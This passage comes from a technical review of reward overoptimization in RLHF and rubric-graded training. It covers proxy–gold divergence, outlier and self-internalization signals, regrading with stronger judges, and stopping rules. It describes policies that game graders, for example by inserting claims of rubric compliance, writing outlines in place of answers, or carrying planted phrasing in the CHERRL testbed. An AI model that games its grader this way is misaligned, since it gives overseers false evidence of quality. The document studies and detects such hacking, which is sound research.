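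A penalty can also help on some prompts and hurt on others. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Llama2-7B on an equal mix of prompts that test helpfulness and prompts that test harmlessness. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, compared the penalized and unpenalized policies with a third policy, trained with the team's own reward model. Counting ties as half, the third policy won 72% of helpfulness comparisons against the unpenalized policy and 77% against the penalized one, so the penalty seems to have made helpful answers slightly worse. On harmlessness prompts, the penalty helped a great deal: the third policy won 78% of comparisons against the unpenalized policy but only 53% against the penalized one. A single stopping point could also be right for one kind of prompt and wrong for the other if quality starts to fall earlier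 on one of them, and expert scores averaged over all prompts would hide the difference.

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, proposed holding the reward near a chosen value instead of stopping training. Their method combined several rewards, each with its own target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an adaptation to a single reward model. The developer first trains without a KL penalty, plots the gold score against the proxy reward, and notes the proxy reward at which the gold score peaked. After repeating this several times, the developer keeps the most cautious value as the target. The developer then trains a new policy to reach the target while staying as close as possible to the initial model. The algorithm puts more weight on the reward when it is below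 the target and less when it is above.

With this design, a developer does not have to decide when to halt the final run, but needs gold scores before it starts. If experts are the gold standard, they would have to regrade checkpoints from several complete runs first. That could be worthwhile for a team that trains many policies with the same grader and prompts. For a single run, it would usually cost more than having experts regrade the run itself.

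### The same rise and fall without a separate proxy

Direct alignment methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons between answers, with no separate reward model and no new samples from the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the summaries, so the gold score again came from an AI judge.

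Win rates rose and then fell as KL distance grew. Under weaker constraints, the policies often did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. In those cases, a developer who finished the pass, as is common, would have shipped a worse model than an earlier checkpoint.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL distance, fitted about as well as Gao's formula. Gao and colleagues used that form for best-of-n. The data support win rates rising and then falling, but they don't show which formula is right, and the choice affects any forecast. The quadratic in d predicts that the whole gain is lost at twice the d where the win rate peaks, while Gao's reinforcement learning formula predicts 2.7 times.

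Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at predicting preferences tracked its win rate, so neither could identify the better checkpoints. Larger policies also declined less, whereas policy size barely moved the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments. This is likely because a directly aligned policy also acts as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a better grader.

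### Retraining the grader and restarting the policy

After halting, a developer can collect fresh judgments on the latest outputs, retrain the grader and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if each of k rounds covers an equal share of the total distance d:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

At a fixed distance, k rounds add βd log k to the gold score. Each round adds less than the one before, with the second adding 0.69βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became too short, but did not test the calculation experimentally.

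Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL distance of about 200 and fell below the initial model's level. Retraining the proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large KL distances. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth.

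Restarting each round from the initial model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's final policy overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the proxy had been trained on newer data. Averaging the final policy's weights with those of its starting point helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

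This result is the most useful one here for a developer deciding whether to return to an earlier checkpoint, because it shows that a better grader may not repair a policy already far past its peak. Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which leaves later training with little to select from. They ran every round for its full 6,000 steps and did not test a restart from the checkpoint with the highest gold score, so the experiment doesn't show how continued training would have done after a timely stop. The long rounds also make it an unfair test of Gao's calculation, which assumes short ones.

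### A warning signal that needs no gold score

Miao and colleagues looked for a sign of overoptimization that a developer could compute during the run without judging quality. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, typically 128 or 256, and its training favours keeping only information that helps predict human preferences. They record the average μ and the covariance Σ of these lists for answers from the initial model. The distance of a new answer s from that cloud is

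$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

This Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the initial answers varied little. If the initial answers follow a normal distribution, the squared distance D² follows a chi-squared distribution. The method flags an answer as an outlier if a distance at least that large would occur less than, say, 1% of the time. The share of flagged answers is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

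With an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as exploiting the reward also lay far from the initial model's answers. The team then used MOP to stop a Llama2-7B run early. On two sets of prompts, GPT-4 preferred the stopped policy to the initial model much more often than it preferred the fully trained policy to the initial model. The stopped policy also beat one trained with a KL penalty. The appendix on this test doesn't give the MOP value at which training stopped, so other teams would have to choose their own threshold.

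MOP measures how unusual an answer is, not how bad it is. A policy that learned to write better research plans than the initial model's might also raise MOP. GPT-4's instructions for spotting exploitation covered repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question, but not fluent answers with false medical claims, which a developer would want experts to catch. A sharp rise in MOP would be a sensible reason to order an expert regrade early, but a weak reason to discard checkpoints without one.

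### When experts replace the gold model

Gold scores are plentiful in these experiments. Wolf and colleagues scored answers to 2,000 prompts every 300 steps, or 40,000 answers in a run of 6,000 steps. Experts would need about 6,700 hours to grade that many at ten minutes each. Simulation also takes computing time (about 700 GPU hours for one set of best-of-n results by Coste and colleagues), but it doesn't require waiting for physicians to grade answers.

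The gold model also gives the same answer the same score every time. Coste and colleagues added noise to the labels used to train the proxies, but they located the decline using noise-free gold scores. These experiments therefore show what happens when a developer can see the true curve, not how well anyone can find its peak from a few dozen scores by experts who disagree. In the invented run above, the gold score falls by only 0.08 between KL distances of 55 and 100. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 across answers, a developer would need independent samples of about 1,200 answers per checkpoint for that drop to equal two standard errors. Disagreement among experts would raise that number, while using the same prompts at both checkpoints could lower it. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to overstate the quality of its checkpoint.

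The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts, so a single prompt can be badly misleading. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score is "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer is a tornado, at −0.34, and among 30,000 it is a pothole, at 0.55.

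Another difference is that the gold model may not match what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't measure this gap, only the one between the proxy and gold models. Those two models also have the same architecture, so their errors may be similar. If both give an exploit too high a score, the measured peak comes later than the true one. An AI reference judge in rubric training has the same weakness. Experts would avoid some of those shared errors, but their judgments are inconsistent.

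The evidence is against finding the peak once, in a simulation or an earlier run, and stopping every later run at the same KL distance. In Gao's experiments, the peak changed with the size of the proxy and the amount of its training data, and reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n to reach a comparable result. KL distance can also grow through changes in style that affect neither score, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter the policy's behaviour. Policies of two sizes peaked at similar KL distances, which is encouraging, but both were optimised against the same proxy.

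The proxy reward might transfer somewhat better than KL distance between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold score. Before a long run, a developer could therefore have experts grade best-of-n selections at several values of n to see what the grader rewards as optimization against it increases. But best-of-n stays close to the initial model, so it would miss exploits that the policy develops only through training.

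Nobody has established that Gao's formulas fit rubric-graded runs, although these runs show a similar rise and fall under stronger AI judges. The proxies in Gao's experiments learned from the gold model's own labels, whereas a rubric grader is often a general-purpose model that follows written instructions and has never seen the experts' verdicts. Gao and colleagues also advise caution in extrapolating, because their policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately and more capable ones might not follow the trend. The KL distance at which an earlier run went wrong is best used to schedule the next expert regrade, with checkpoints saved before and after that distance.

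## Rubric training runs graded again by stronger judges

Four studies from 2026 are closer than Gao's experiments to what a developer does when training with a rubric grader. In each, researchers trained a policy against a grader and then had outputs from later steps graded again. Three teams used stronger AI models for the second grading, and the fourth used the training grader with stricter instructions. No experts graded these outputs, so each "best step" below is only the best according to an AI judge.

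| Run | Policy | Training grader | Reference judge | Graded every | Best step | Best and later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 steps | About 240 | 31.2, then 28.2 on average over steps 400–600 |
| Yang and colleagues, science | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 steps | About 200 | 67.5, then about 46 at step 600 |
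| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Panel of three frontier models | 25 steps | About 250 | 37.9, then 36.0 at step 450 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, science | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Panel of three frontier models | 25 steps | About 250 | 35.7, then 35.3 at step 450 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | Qwen3-4B | Doubao-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 steps | 0 (untrained) | 55.8, then 23.8 at step 300 |
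| *OPD Before RL*, science | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, stricter prompt | Various steps | Not given | 40.4 at step 600, where the training grader gave 83.0 |

Scores are out of 100, but the studies use different prompts, rubrics and judges, so comparisons between them mean little. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is the only study that repeated its main runs, using three random seeds. The best steps in the other studies come from single runs, and we don't know how much they would change if those runs were repeated.

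### What stopping at the peak would have recovered

The clearest evidence on the value of stopping comes from Yang and colleagues, although they were testing a way to prevent the decline. Their method, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, so the same easy criterion doesn't earn the policy credit every time. The grader scores all responses to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their rewards comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

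The team trained policies of three sizes with and without dropout. Sonnet graded their answers to 1,000 medical or 368 science prompts from outside the training data. The table gives Sonnet's scores, and each dropout column uses whichever of the two dropout rates scored higher.

| Run | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 | Same steps, with dropout | Peak with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
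| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 28.8 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 20.1 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 63.4 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 53.6 |

In all six settings, returning to the peak checkpoint would have recovered more points than dropout did. For the 8B science policy, the peak was 17.1 points above the late average, while dropout raised that average by 7.0. For the 8B medical policy, the figures were 3.0 and about 2. If a developer returns to the peak, dropout adds only 0.2 to 3.3 points.

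The peaks are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of about 30 noisy scores. This can't explain the losses of 16 to 22 points in science, but it matters more in medicine, where differences between runs also matter. The 4B medical run had a late average of 23.2 without dropout and 26.2 with 50% dropout, but when the team repeated the dropout run, its late average was 23.1. Two runs with the same settings therefore differed by as much as dropout had appeared to gain.

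In the science run, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points in about 400 steps, so a few evaluations after the peak would probably have been enough for a developer to justify stopping and returning to step 200. The reward on training prompts didn't reveal this decline, averaging 95% over steps 400–600. In the medical run, the decline was slow enough that a developer might have waited much longer to be sure. Waiting would have used more compute but would not have made the shipped model worse, provided someone had saved the checkpoint from step 240.

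Dropout is still useful for teams that can't regrade regularly, since it needs no reference scores during the run. It also reduces the loss from stopping late. With 50% dropout, the 8B science policy lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, about 5 fewer than without dropout.

### Why the size of the gap is a poor stopping signal

Yang and colleagues diagnose exploitation when the grader's score rises while Sonnet's falls. They don't interpret the gap between the two scores, because a constant bias in either judge changes the gap without moving the peak.

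Their results show that the gap can be a poor guide to how much a policy has declined. In the 8B medical run, it grew from 29 to 44 points, so it was already wide before the decline. Over steps 400–600, the gap averaged 40.3 points in medicine and 37.2 in science, but the science policy had fallen more than five times as far from its peak, so a developer who used the gap to decide which run to halt first would have wrongly chosen the medical run.

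The gap is no more useful for comparing training methods. The team also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the responses to a prompt differ. In medicine, the POW3R run had a late gap of 40.2 points, almost the same as the ordinary run, but its Sonnet score was 1.2 points lower. At 1.7B, the medical policy with 30% dropout had a slightly wider gap than the ordinary policy but a higher Sonnet score.

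The direction of the curves is more reliable evidence, unless Sonnet's errors changed during training. For example, Sonnet might have scored answers more harshly as they became more repetitive, even when they still met the rubric's criteria. This remains possible because Yang and colleagues report no comparison between Sonnet and human graders.

The answers suggest that the decline was real. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every late answer from the 8B science policy also hit the length limit, so some of the fall in science scores may come from answers being cut off. A developer could have confirmed the problem by reading a dozen answers.

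### How much of the new credit is wrong

A falling score doesn't show what the policy is learning in its place. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at this through the criteria that a policy had just started to satisfy according to its grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) in one pair of runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in another. Every 25 steps, the grader and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The exploitation rate at a checkpoint is

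$$X = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. $N_k$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members mark the criterion as unmet, and 0 otherwise. If the newly credited criteria total 200 points and the panel unanimously rejects 78 of those points, the rate is 39%. This measure is cautious because one lenient panel member is enough to keep a credit from counting as rejected.

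With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to small policies. With the strong grader, the rate did not trend upwards in either subject.

The exploitation rate helps explain why the two scores diverge, but it is a poor signal for when to stop training. A rule that stopped training once most new credit was wrong would have ended the weak-grader science run at its first evaluation, before the panel's score rose from about 30 to nearly 36. In the 32-billion-parameter medical run, the panel's score was highest at the final checkpoint, step 400, even though the exploitation rate had been climbing.

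One reason is that the rate is a share, so it can rise because real improvements are running out, even if the policy gains no more false credit than before. The rate also leaves out credit that the policy loses. Because the policy writes one answer per prompt at each checkpoint, some "new" credits reflect only chance differences between two answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used AI models to classify 53,447 wrong credits by the grader's mistake. In 36.0% of them, the grader had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, it had credited something the answer only implied, and in 29.4%, it had accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both graders, although the weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes. Experts with little time could therefore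 concentrate on criteria with several requirements from the start of a run. But the categories describe the grader's mistakes, so a new exploit by the policy could fall into an existing category.

### Stopping compared with a better grader

Stopping the weak-grader medical run at step 250 instead of step 450 would have improved the panel's score only slightly. That score rose from 24.6 before training to 37.9 at step 250, then fell to 36.0 by step 450, a loss of about 14% of the gain.

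The result was similar on HealthBench with a different judge. GPT-4.1 graded the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts every 50 steps, and the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but the scores they list give a loss of 19%.

With the strong grader, the same policy scored 31.9 on HealthBench at step 350 and 31.6 at step 450. Stopping the weak-grader run at its peak would have saved 1.5 points, but the strong-grader run scored 2.7 points above that peak. A developer who sees a divergence like this should consider replacing the grader as well as stopping. GPT-OSS-120B is much more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini, so switching graders may mean training for fewer steps.

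Expert labels support treating GPT-OSS-120B as the stronger of the two graders, but they don't show that the panel is better than it. On about 3,200 criteria in each subject, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science against the expert labels, while GPT-4o-mini had 76.3 and 74.5. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, so when the panel rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, it is hard to say which of them an expert would support.

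### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Panel grading at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. The developer puts the rubric into the policy's instructions and has the policy write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. For each answer, the developer then computes the probability that the same policy assigns to it with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is

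$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

$o_{ij}$ is the jth answer to prompt i, n is 300 and K is 10. Each ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one). $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is computed with the rubric in the context, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ with only the user's prompt.

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more probable when the policy has the rubric, and a gap closer to zero is better. Suppose the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, which gives a gap of −0.3. If training teaches the policy to write such answers without the rubric, the averages might become −0.7 and −0.6, and the gap shrinks to −0.1.

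This should work if answers written with the rubric in view are good by the rubric's standards. In the weak-grader medical run, the panel scored those answers between 75 and 83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 38. A policy that learns to meet the criteria makes those good answers more probable, but there is no reason to expect this from a policy that learns phrases that merely fool the grader.

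In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The proxy reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint every time, whereas the gap peaked in the middle of training when the grader was weak. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, choosing a checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by proxy reward.

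The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because two curves that both rise for half a run will correlate strongly wherever they peak. The positions of the peaks are better evidence, but they too come from only six runs with one seed each. Mahmoud and colleagues report that both measures peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter medical policy, but the exact match means little because the panel's scores at steps 250 and 350 differed by only 0.03 points.

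Answer length does not seem to explain the results. Answers grew about fourfold in the weak-grader medical run and less than threefold in the strong-grader one, but the gap kept closing only in the strong-grader run. A developer could reasonably compute the gap at every checkpoint and order an expert regrade when it stops closing. But the gap is still measured against the rubric, which can be wrong about quality.

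### When rubric agreement holds and overall quality falls

The strong-grader medical run is the hardest case for any rule based on agreement. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria. During training, their scores stayed close, exploitation did not grow, and the self-internalization gap kept narrowing until the end. A developer watching these measures would have seen no reason to stop.

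Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the final policy with the untrained model on 500 medical prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%, or about 82% excluding ties. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7.

| | Untrained model | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
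| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the decline. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether statements were true or whether something unwanted was absent. By the end of training, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria for containing something, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of those for truth or absence. Its answers had almost tripled in length and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. These are correlations, and the team did not test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would prevent the decline.

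Experts who marked only the rubric's criteria would probably have approved this run as well. If they also compared whole answers and preferred the untrained model to every checkpoint, the right decision would be to rewrite the rubric and release none of the checkpoints.

The 78.4% warrants caution. The judges were told to favour a short, accurate answer over a long list with several errors. That standard is sensible for medicine, but the contrast it draws closely matches how the policies had changed. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against experts only on individual criteria, not on this kind of comparison. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41 and the judges preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the comparisons with a winner.

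*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides independent support, using a different policy, grader and pair of judges, neither of which saw a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of decided comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%, averaged over three seeds. In science, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 1.2% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. DeepSeek apparently preferred the trained policy's fuller science answers despite their length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. The medical reversal therefore looks fairly solid, but in science a developer could reach opposite decisions depending on which AI judge they used. Human experts would have to settle that disagreement.

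### A collapse before the first evaluation

Frequent evaluation matters most when quality falls early. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics for 300 steps and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each prompt, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The criteria came from physicians, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both measures.

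Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1. In runs that saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, appropriateness was highest before training, at 55.8, and fell to 35.9 by the first checkpoint and 23.8 by step 300. More than 60% of that drop occurred before a developer on that schedule would have seen any results.

Choosing a checkpoint can't resolve this conflict, because returning to the initial model also gives up the gain in coverage. The heaviest penalty for moving away from that model kept appropriateness at 49.3 but also held coverage down to 28.4. Halving the limit on answer length didn't help either, since appropriateness was still only 27.1.

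Changing how the reward combined the same criteria worked better. When the grader read the whole checklist and gave one score, appropriateness ended at 36.7 and coverage at 34.9, compared with 26.0 and 32.1 for the usual weighted sum. The paper's own method of grouping criteria did about as well. Both methods still left appropriateness about 17 points below the untrained model's 54.1.

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers, without any reinforcement learning, reached 66.3 on appropriateness and matched the best coverage. Although it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam benchmark, a developer who compared all the candidates before release might well have chosen it over every checkpoint from the reinforcement learning runs.

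The collapse did not happen in every subject. On a different set of appropriateness criteria used across four subjects, the score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. Using the medical run to decide when to stop training would have lost real progress in writing.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is better validated against physicians than most reference judges in these studies. On 29,511 verdicts from HealthBench's validation data, it scored 0.62 on balanced F1 (similar to macro-F1), compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about complex responses, scoring 0.45 compared with the physicians' 0.57. That is a concern here because the trained policy's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's.

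The measured loss also depended on how closely the judge was related to the training grader. By the scores of Doubao-lite, which is from the same model family as the grader, training raised coverage by 17.7 points and lowered appropriateness by 8.2. By DeepSeek's scores for the same answers, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by 28.1. A developer who regraded with Doubao-lite would probably have judged the run a success.

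The two judges also disagreed more after training. The share of the physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite credited but DeepSeek rejected rose from 27.5% for the untrained model to 44–46% after training, depending on the seed. This resembles the rise in overcredit that a developer would look for, but the comparison is between two evaluation judges, not between the training grader and experts.

### The same judge with stricter instructions

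A regrade doesn't always need a stronger model. *OPD Before RL* compared two ways of preparing a policy for rubric training in science. One was supervised fine-tuning on answers that a larger model wrote when given the rubric. The other was on-policy distillation, in which the policy writes its own answers and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both policies then trained with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

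At step 600, the grader gave the fine-tuned policy 0.830 and the distilled policy 0.894. The team searched the answers for phrases that claimed correctness or compliance with the rubric, and found them in 75.2% of the fine-tuned policy's answers and 1.7% of the distilled policy's. Qwen3-32B then regraded the same answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The fine-tuned policy's score fell to 0.404, while the distilled policy's fell to 0.889.

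Most of the wrong credit therefore came from the team's instructions to the grader, not from the grader's lack of ability. When the team also removed credit for missing or empty quotations, the fine-tuned policy's score fell only from 0.422 to 0.404. A developer could regrade every checkpoint this way for little more than the cost of ordinary grading, and could use the stricter instructions in training if they changed the scores. The two policies had the same grader and the same number of reinforcement learning steps but very different outcomes, which shows that the right stopping step depends on the starting point.

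Answers without the suspicious phrases kept their original scores in the regrade, so 0.889 shows that this exploit was rare, but not that the distilled policy's answers deserved nearly full marks. In those answers, the regrade would have missed grader errors of the kind Mahmoud and colleagues found, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when only one part was met. For final comparisons on held-out prompts, *OPD Before RL* graded every answer with GPT-4o-mini under similarly strict instructions. Mahmoud's team had chosen the same model as its weak grader, and *OPD Before RL* gives no figure for either judge's agreement with people.

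In a second run, the policy learned a different exploit. The team had stopped telling the larger model to maximize the rubric score when writing the training examples. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned policy began to write outlines of what a good answer should discuss instead of discussing it. By step 896, a new search rule flagged 42.6% of its answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The search for claims of compliance would probably have missed most of these outlines, so a developer who screens answers by phrase should still send experts a random sample of the ones that pass.

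## Stopping rules tested against known answers

Researchers could identify the best steps in the runs above only after grading every checkpoint of a finished run. During training, a developer sees only the scores so far. A stopping rule specifies in advance which pattern of scores will end the run. To measure how often a rule is wrong, researchers need runs in which they know when exploitation began or quality peaked. They have obtained such runs by planting a flaw in the grader, simulating training curves, and labelling outputs afterwards.

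### Five kinds of rule

In this invented run, experts regrade the policy every 50 steps. D is the gap between the proxy reward G and the expert score E. M is the share of the highest-scoring answers that contain a suspicious phrase. All figures are percentages.

| Step | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50 | 56 | 62 | 67 | 71 | 75 | 78 | 80 |
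| E | 45 | 50 | 56 | 60 | 62 | 61 | 59 | 56 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| M | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 45 | 60 |

In the formulas below, t counts evaluations, and μ₀ = 6 and σ₀ = 0.8 are the mean and standard deviation of the gap over the first four evaluations.

| Rule | Stop at the first evaluation where | Settings | Stops at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | $D_t \ge c$ | c = 20 | 400 |
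| Change from the run's own baseline | $D_t > \mu_0 + 2\sigma_0$ | First four evaluations | 250 |
| Consecutive declines | $E_t < E_{t-1} < \dots < E_{t-k}$ | k = 2 | 350 |
| Cumulative change | $C_t \ge h$, with $C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + D_t - \mu_0 - a)$ | a = 1, h = 5 | 300 |
| Joint rule | $D_t \ge c$ and $M_t \ge m$ | c = 10, m = 20 | 300 |

The expert score peaks at step 250, and all five rules leave the developer with that checkpoint if someone saved it. In this run, the rules differ only in how much compute is used after the peak. In other runs, they would fail in different ways.

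A grader that always gives 25 points too many would trigger a fixed ceiling at the first evaluation, even though this constant bias doesn't change the best stopping point. An agreement floor has the same weakness. Comparing the run with its own early checkpoints removes the constant bias, but it assumes that those checkpoints were free of exploitation, and four values are too few to estimate normal variation well. In the example, this rule stops at a gap of 9 while the expert score is still rising. If that score had continued to 70, the rule would have ended a good run.

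The rule that counts declines uses the expert score directly, and the number of declines it tolerates, k, is called its patience. The cumulative rule (CUSUM) adds up small excesses over the baseline, so it can detect a slow drift. If the gap were 2 points above normal at every evaluation, CUSUM would trigger at the fifth, even though no single value would look alarming. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) considered CUSUM but chose to count declines, because "how many bad evals before we stop" is easy for people who run a training platform to understand. They did not compare the two methods.

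The joint rule requires a second sign of exploitation, so a chance movement in one signal can't end the run. But the developer has to know which phrase or habit to count.

Some rules use only the training reward. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, propose stopping when

$$\frac{\bar r_t - \bar r_{t-k}}{\bar r_t - \bar r_1} \le \delta$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the average reward at step t, k is here a number of training steps, and δ is a small threshold. The run ends once the last k steps have added only a small part of the total gain. In training on mathematics problems, Ghosh and colleagues found that 70–80% of the improvement came before the reward levelled off, so the rule could save a lot of compute. Mathematics answers are checkable, and a plateau there probably means that learning has slowed. With a rubric grader, the reward can keep rising long after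 the expert score has peaked, and this rule would let the run continue.

### False alarms, misses and delay

A false alarm is a stop on a run that was still improving. A miss is a run that declines without triggering the rule. Onset is the step at which exploitation begins, and delay is the number of steps from onset to the stop.

Suppose 20 of 100 runs decline, and a rule stops 18 of them along with 8 of the 80 healthy ones. Its false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%. Its recall, the share of declining runs it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of stopped runs that were declining, is 18/26, or 69%. If only 5 runs in 100 declined and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 32%. A developer whose runs rarely decline should therefore expect most alarms to be false, even from a fairly good rule.

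A false alarm does little harm if the developer can resume the run, but a miss can lead the developer to ship a worse policy to users. This is a reason to prefer a sensitive rule that triggers more expert grading over one that ends the run automatically.

Studies also differ in whether they count false alarms by whole run, by answer, or by the change on one prompt between two checkpoints. A false-alarm rate for answers is little help in estimating how often a developer would halt a healthy run.

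### A flaw planted in the grader

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a testbed, CHERRL, in which the researchers know what the policy can exploit. One AI judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second looks for a single planted feature, and the policy trains on

$$r = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's score, b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main runs. The clean score serves as the gold score, and the team can see the two parts separately, unlike in ordinary runs such as those of Mahmoud and colleagues.

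The team trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. On each dataset, they planted four features in separate runs: particular words, a warm closing tone, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout.

They located onset using two signals. The first is the average gap between r and the clean score. Because the bonus is either 0.5 or nothing, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earned it. The second is the share of answers scoring at least 0.99 in which a fixed text pattern detects the shortcut. They averaged each signal over five neighbouring steps and set onset at the first step where both averages passed their thresholds. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The onset in the table is the most common of the 12 results. The last two columns show where two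 automatic detectors, described below, placed it.

| Run | Onset | Range over 12 threshold pairs | Log-reading agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
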